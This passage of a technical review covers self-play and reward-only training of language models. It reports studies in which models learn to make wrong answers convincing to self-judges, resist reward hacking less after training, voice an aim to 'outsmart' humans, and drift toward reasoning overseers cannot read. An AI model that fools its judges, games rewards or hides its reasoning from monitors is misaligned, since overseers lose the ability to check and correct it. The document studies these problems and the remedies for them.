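| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| R-Zero, for comparison | 67.6 | 36.3 |

Training the task-setter mattered most, but the version with an untrained task-setter still did slightly better than R-Zero, which trains its task-setter but gives it no human questions. None of these versions removes the human questions from only the prompt or only the solver's training data, so it is unclear from this experiment which use matters more.

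The choice of examples also affects what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues drew the human questions from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, and mathematics questions helped in many other subjects too.

### Training against a model's own judgement

Many tasks have no program, document or reliable vote to supply the right answer. A common alternative is to have the model judge its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on these judgments.

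The experiment used Qwen3 models and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. For each problem, each model wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the answer key. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used the key only to measure true accuracy. The required answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

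After two rounds of training, the four-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

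| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| The same model, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |
| The same model, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Telling the judge to recompute the answer helped little, and the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing the two cut this to 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. A judge that sees a plausible answer apparently tends to find reasons to accept it, although the same model can solve 93% of these problems on its own.

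When three judges supplied the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the answers also fooled a larger judge that was not used in training. When the reward instead came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the deception, but the model's accuracy in mathematics still stayed about the same.

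The remedy also works only if the judge can solve the task. In a test on selecting programs, committing to an answer first helped an eight-billion-parameter judge but hurt one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. R-Zero's vote has a similar weakness, since it depends on the solver's independent attempts and becomes less accurate as questions get harder.

How often the model is wrong limits the size of the problem, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy can never exceed the error rate. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about nine percentage points.

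### Why staying close to a reference does not repair the reward

DPO already pulls the model towards a reference policy, and Zhou set the strength of this pull to 0.1. A stronger pull would have slowed the change but not corrected its direction.

Suppose the reference gives a correct answer 20% of the time, a convincing wrong answer 52% of the time and an unconvincing wrong answer 28% of the time. These are close to the figures for Zhou's model before training. The judge gives the first two a reward of 1 and the third a reward of 0. The formula for the penalised solution then gives:

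| λ | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Unconvincing and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| 1 | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 72% | almost 0% |

Correct answers and convincing wrong answers earn the same reward, so their ratio stays the same at every λ. The penalty controls how far the model follows the judge but carries no information about where the judge is wrong. In the experiment, accuracy did not even reach 28%, probably because training moves probability between answers to the same question, and on the hardest questions the model had almost no correct answers to move it to.

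A reference model can help when the reward fails only on outputs the reference rarely produces, such as gibberish instructions in Language Self-Play. It helps less with plausible mistakes, because the reference already makes them often. In driving, 30 minutes of human data could be enough partly because the simulator detected collisions reliably.

### Safety drift and an outside supervisor

Self-play can also change behaviour that the reward does not measure. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model with Absolute Zero, the model described in its reasoning an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they called an "uh-oh moment".

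In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in six models trained with Absolute Zero or R-Zero. They then repeated the training with a separate language model as supervisor. The supervisor reviewed the tasks, reasoning, answers and results, and a summary of its criticisms went into the prompt for later steps. The supervisor could point out errors and risks but not supply solutions.

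Each sequence below gives results for the starting model, ordinary self-play and self-play with the supervisor, in that order. The first measure is the percentage of harmful requests or attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The second is the percentage of cases where the model resisted *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how its success is measured. The last two columns show how the supervisor changed programming and mathematics scores compared with ordinary self-play.

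| Model | Successful attacks | Resisted reward hacking | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Coder-3B | 15.6 → 24.1 → 22.5 | 53.7 → 58.5 → 58.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 20.9 → 19.7 → 19.1 | 56.1 → 36.6 → 46.3 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Absolute Zero, Coder-7B | 18.2 → 21.1 → 16.2 | 58.5 → 53.7 → 61.0 | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| Absolute Zero, Coder-14B | 13.7 → 15.6 → 13.9 | 73.2 → 65.9 → 70.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
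| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1 → 16.0 → 10.0 | 56.1 → 29.3 → 53.7 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2 → 12.8 → 7.9 | 61.0 → 34.1 → 73.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |

After ordinary self-play, attacks became more successful on three models and less successful on the other three. Resistance to reward hacking fell in five of the six, most sharply with R-Zero.

The supervisor reduced successful attacks on all six models, but the 3B model's attack success rate remained well above its starting level. Three models also ended less resistant to reward hacking than they started. All the resistance scores are multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test has only 41 cases. If so, the 4B model fell short of its starting score by one case and the 7B model by four.

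With the supervisor, five of the six models scored lower in either programming or mathematics than with ordinary self-play, by up to 1.8 points. Only the 14B model improved in both.

Some of the safety gain came from adding fixed safety instructions to the prompt. For the 8B model, these instructions raised resistance to reward hacking from 34.1% to 43.9%, and the supervisor's feedback raised it to 73.2%. The most useful feedback was on the results of running or checking answers. Reviewing about 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit.

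A KL penalty might not prevent this kind of drift even if it kept the model close to its reference during training. The penalty is computed only on the training prompts, which in these loops are mostly programming and reasoning tasks. Unless some of the tasks include harmful requests, the model's answers to such requests can change without increasing the penalty.

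## Reasoning models: reward-only training and drift from human language

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. During training, it usually attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model has no opponent or partner, but as in self-play, it learns from its own output, so it can become better than the people whose text it first imitated. Training can also pull the model towards human text, but developers often weaken this pull or leave it out.

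The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model's reasoning can become hard for people to follow without lowering the reward. When overseers can't read that reasoning, they lose a way to see what the model intends. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) argues that safety increasingly depends on this kind of oversight.

### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early and influential example of reward-only training. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if wrong, with a further reward for using the required layout. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The weight applies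 to the whole attempt, so training also reinforces any odd phrase in a successful one.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without showing it any worked solutions by people. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### Keeping, replacing or removing the reference

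R1-Zero had a KL penalty, but with a weight of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps, because the model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would restrict what it could explore.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty. It argues that a reasoning model can end up far from the initial model anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. That explains why a strong penalty would hinder training, but not why a weak one would do harm. DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same base model. However, the paper's step-by-step comparison attributes the whole rise from 30% to 50% to five other changes, so it doesn't show what removing the penalty contributed.

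*UloRL* (2025) removes the penalty, as DAPO does. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the penalty for tasks with checkable answers and leaves it out of the main results for other tasks.

Suppose a base model's attempts are correct and clearly written 15% of the time, correct but garbled 5% of the time, and wrong 80% of the time. The formula for the penalised solution implies that exact training with a fixed reference and a small penalty would almost eliminate the wrong attempts. The clear and garbled ones earn the same reward, so they would keep their three-to-one ratio and end up at about 75% and 25%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limit where the penalty approaches zero as a filtered version of the base model that keeps only its correct answers.

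Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, every mixture of clear and garbled attempts earns the same reward as long as the answers are right, so the model's writing can drift by chance. Replacing the reference allows similar drift over a longer period. If the share of garbled attempts happens to rise from 25% to 40% before a replacement, the penalty no longer pulls the model back toward 25%.

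Reasoning algorithms also limit how much the policy can change in one update, but small steps can still add up to a large departure.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove when such drift can happen. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training described above. They treat human language as a fixed but unknown distribution H over pairs of working and answer, given a question. The drift of a model π is

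KL(H ‖ π),

averaged over questions. This is the forward KL, so it is large when the model rarely writes what people write. The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length and that H gives every possible text some probability, however small.

Their first theorem is that reward training permits unlimited drift. The proof constructs an extreme policy that always gives the best answer, preceded by the working that people are least likely to write, and mixes it with the starting model. As the extreme policy's share grows, the reward never falls, but the probability of ordinary human text approaches zero. When the starting model's share is one in a thousand, the drift has risen by about log 1,000, or 6.9, and it keeps rising without limit as that share shrinks.

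The theorem shows that the reward alone doesn't prevent drift, but it doesn't show that training would move towards such a policy. It also covers only training without a penalty. With a fixed reference and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalised solution gives every text at least exp(−1/λ) times its probability under the reference. Its drift can therefore exceed the reference's by at most 1/λ, which is 25 at λ = 0.04 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. Each time the reference is replaced, drift can increase by up to that amount again.

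The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning cannot make a model drift from human language without limit. Sullivan and Koller define supervised training as a process in which the model never fits the dataset's distribution worse than it did at the start. Because the dataset is itself a fixed distance from human language, the model stays within some finite distance of human language too.

That distance can be enormous. The limit in the proof grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability under H and its probability under the dataset's distribution. If each word of some 100-word text is half as likely under the dataset's distribution as under H, the ratio for that text is 2^100, or about 10^30. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular reward-trained one.

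Their third theorem is that any cap on drift limits expected reward, and some higher cap would always allow more. They conclude that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving frontier models this way, and that better monitoring may require accepting lower performance.

### What a cap on drift would cost

In the proof of the third theorem, the policy with the highest reward puts all its probability on one answer to each question. People sometimes give other answers, so this policy gives zero probability to something people write, and its drift is infinite even if its reasoning is in perfect English.

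The theorem also leaves open how much reward a given cap costs, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. A simple case gives an idea. Suppose people solve a problem with probability h, and a model solves it with probability s. When the model is right, it writes exactly what people write when they are right, and when it is wrong, it writes what they write when they are wrong. Its drift is then

h log( h/s ) + (1 − h) log( (1 − h)/(1 − s) ).

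| Model's accuracy | Drift if people solve it 60% of the time | Drift if people solve it once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 3.0 | 9.2 |

These amounts are small for a whole solution. A model that gave each word of a 100-word human solution half the probability that people do would have a drift of 69. A drift cap of 10 would allow 99.99% accuracy in both columns, with working containing only things people write.

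Sullivan and Koller argue that drift in the answers is still language drift. If a model wrote the faulty reasoning that people usually give for a problem but then gave the right answer, its words would have changed their meaning. But the model can instead write the rare correct solutions more often, as it does in the example. Their argument is stronger for problems that people practically never solve, where a model may need ideas that no one has written down. Even then, the theorem doesn't imply that the model must express those ideas in unreadable language.

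Because of the direction of the KL, a low drift also doesn't mean that an overseer could read the model's working. If a model wrote exactly like people half the time and produced gibberish the other half, its drift would be at most log 2, or about 0.69. That is less than the drift of the 99% accurate model in the first column, which never writes gibberish. The measure is still suited to a proof about whether drift has a limit.

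### The cost of rewarding one language

Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on the third theorem, but they cite DeepSeek's attempt to stop R1-Zero's successor from mixing languages. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language.

In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The model gradually mixed languages more without the reward, while its language consistency remained stable with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made it slightly worse in programming. Sullivan and Koller also question whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

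The full DeepSeek-R1 also began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The more readable R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero, but it had other extra training too, so the scores don't isolate the effect of readability.

How much the constraint hurts performance also depends on how training imposes it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. A model rewarded only for correct answers usually reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. One remedy was to give a bonus, from the start of training, for answering in the question's language. The researchers' own method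 began with reasoning in which 30% of the steps were in the target language, then raised the proportion required for the bonus from 10% to 95%.

The table averages their results on difficult mathematics problems over the five languages.

| Training | Accuracy, 4B model | Steps in target language | Accuracy, 8B model | Steps in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.9% | 1% | 40.0% | 7% |
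| Language bonus from the start | 26.8% | 93% | 31.8% | 98% |
| Gradually rising requirement | 33.0% | 98% | 38.3% | 98% |

Imposing the target language all at once lowered accuracy by six to eight points. The gradual method did not lower accuracy on the smaller model and lowered it by less than two points on the larger one. The two methods used different examples before reward training, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. Still, much of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from keeping the language consistent came from the method used to do it.

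A KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits, which is useful only if the designer wants them. In this case the reference mostly reasoned in English, so the penalty slowed the change to other languages and made the reasoning less readable for the intended users. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the reference with the current policy whenever the divergence exceeded 0.2.

### Familiar and novel tasks

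Sullivan and Koller's experiments instead examine when reward training causes drift in practice. They expected drift on tasks that are new to a model. Training on a familiar task can make existing behaviour more frequent, but a new task requires the model to discover new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing.

Researchers trained three small base models on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Each model had five runs of supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions and five runs of reward training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

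Before training, the models often answered the question and then wrote another question of their own. The automatic scoring used the last answer, so a model could fail even after solving the problem. The second column counts an attempt as correct if either its first or its last answer was right.

| Model | Right before training | After reward training | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
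| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% |

The task was already familiar to Qwen, while Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under the automatic scoring could come from learning to stop after its first answer alone.

The researchers couldn't compute the drift in their theorems, so they tested how easily other models could follow the working:

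1. Cut off each piece of working at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through.
2. Give each part to three small chat models, without the question.
3. Have them guess the answer that the trained model went on to give, whether or not it was correct.
4. Compare their success on reward-trained and supervised models across all ten points.

In the table, a negative number means readers found the reward-trained model's written reasoning harder to follow. The second row compares versions with similar accuracy. In the last row, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

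| Comparison | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Most accurate versions, read by sibling runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow but barely affected Qwen's. The last row suggests that separate runs of Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions, as separate runs of self-play settled on incompatible conventions in the traffic game and in Diplomacy. If so, a model may still be bad at following the reasoning of another model that had the same starting weights and training data.

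Some of Llama's working shows a shift in meaning. In one problem, John adopts a dog and pays $100, less a 30% discount, to have it groomed. The reward-trained model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the right price for the grooming, and the confused wording didn't affect its reward.

But the test may partly measure how early the answer becomes clear. Several of the reward-trained examples restate the problem's facts before calculating anything, so a reader who sees only half of the working has less to go on, even if every sentence is plain. The supervised models also imitated GSM8K's solutions, a style that the chat models may already have learned well. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that working can make sense line by line but still omit steps that only a strong model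 could supply.

The evidence for the role of novelty is also limited. Qwen was the only model familiar with the task, so any other difference between it and the other two models could explain the result. Testing one model on both familiar and novel tasks would separate these explanations.

### Twenty-four runs with and without the penalty

DAPO has no KL penalty, so those experiments can't show whether one would have prevented the drift. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) varied the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. A program checked that the sentence was correct, and they subtracted some reward for each token to imitate the pressure on reasoning models to be brief.

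Most of the events allowed two correct sentences that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". People use both, depending on the context. The researchers tried four length penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token) and two KL weights (0 and 0.04), with three random seeds for each combination, for 24 runs in total.

Under the penalised solution, if both sentences are correct and the short one saves one token, the ratio of the short sentence's probability to the long one's should rise by a factor of exp(length penalty/KL weight). The table applies this to a model that starts out equally likely to produce either sentence.

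| Length penalty | Short form, KL weight 0.04 | Short form, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | anything from 0% to 100% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 100% |

The experiment followed this pattern. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. With the KL penalty, it shifted toward the short form more gradually.

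With neither penalty, the preference ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Neither form earned more reward than the other, so the preference was random, just as the side of the road that self-play agents drive on can be. A model can therefore drift from human usage even when drifting brings no reward.

The researchers also tested constructions that were not in the training data. The model began to omit "that" after "sure" and "so", both with and without the KL penalty. It began to prefer "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house" only without the penalty. Of the other three unrelated constructions, two didn't change, and in the third the model already used the short form almost every time.

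A KL weight of 0.04 is 40 times the one DeepSeek used. At DeepSeek's weight, a length penalty of 0.01 would multiply the ratio by about 22,000, so even a fixed reference would do almost nothing to preserve the long form.

All of these sentences are ordinary English, so the experiment shows a loss of variety rather than unreadable text. Clark and colleagues also looked for harder language in nine recent large models. All nine used more rare word combinations than people do, and more phrases like "this asymmetry bites", in which a thing does something that normally only living creatures do. In the smaller Olmo family, the difference between a model's wording and a machine paraphrase of it grew from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model. This fits the idea that reward training makes language harder, but the three models differ in other training too.

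The trend can also reverse. The researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, on several measures of difficult language in chat, coding and essays. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them.
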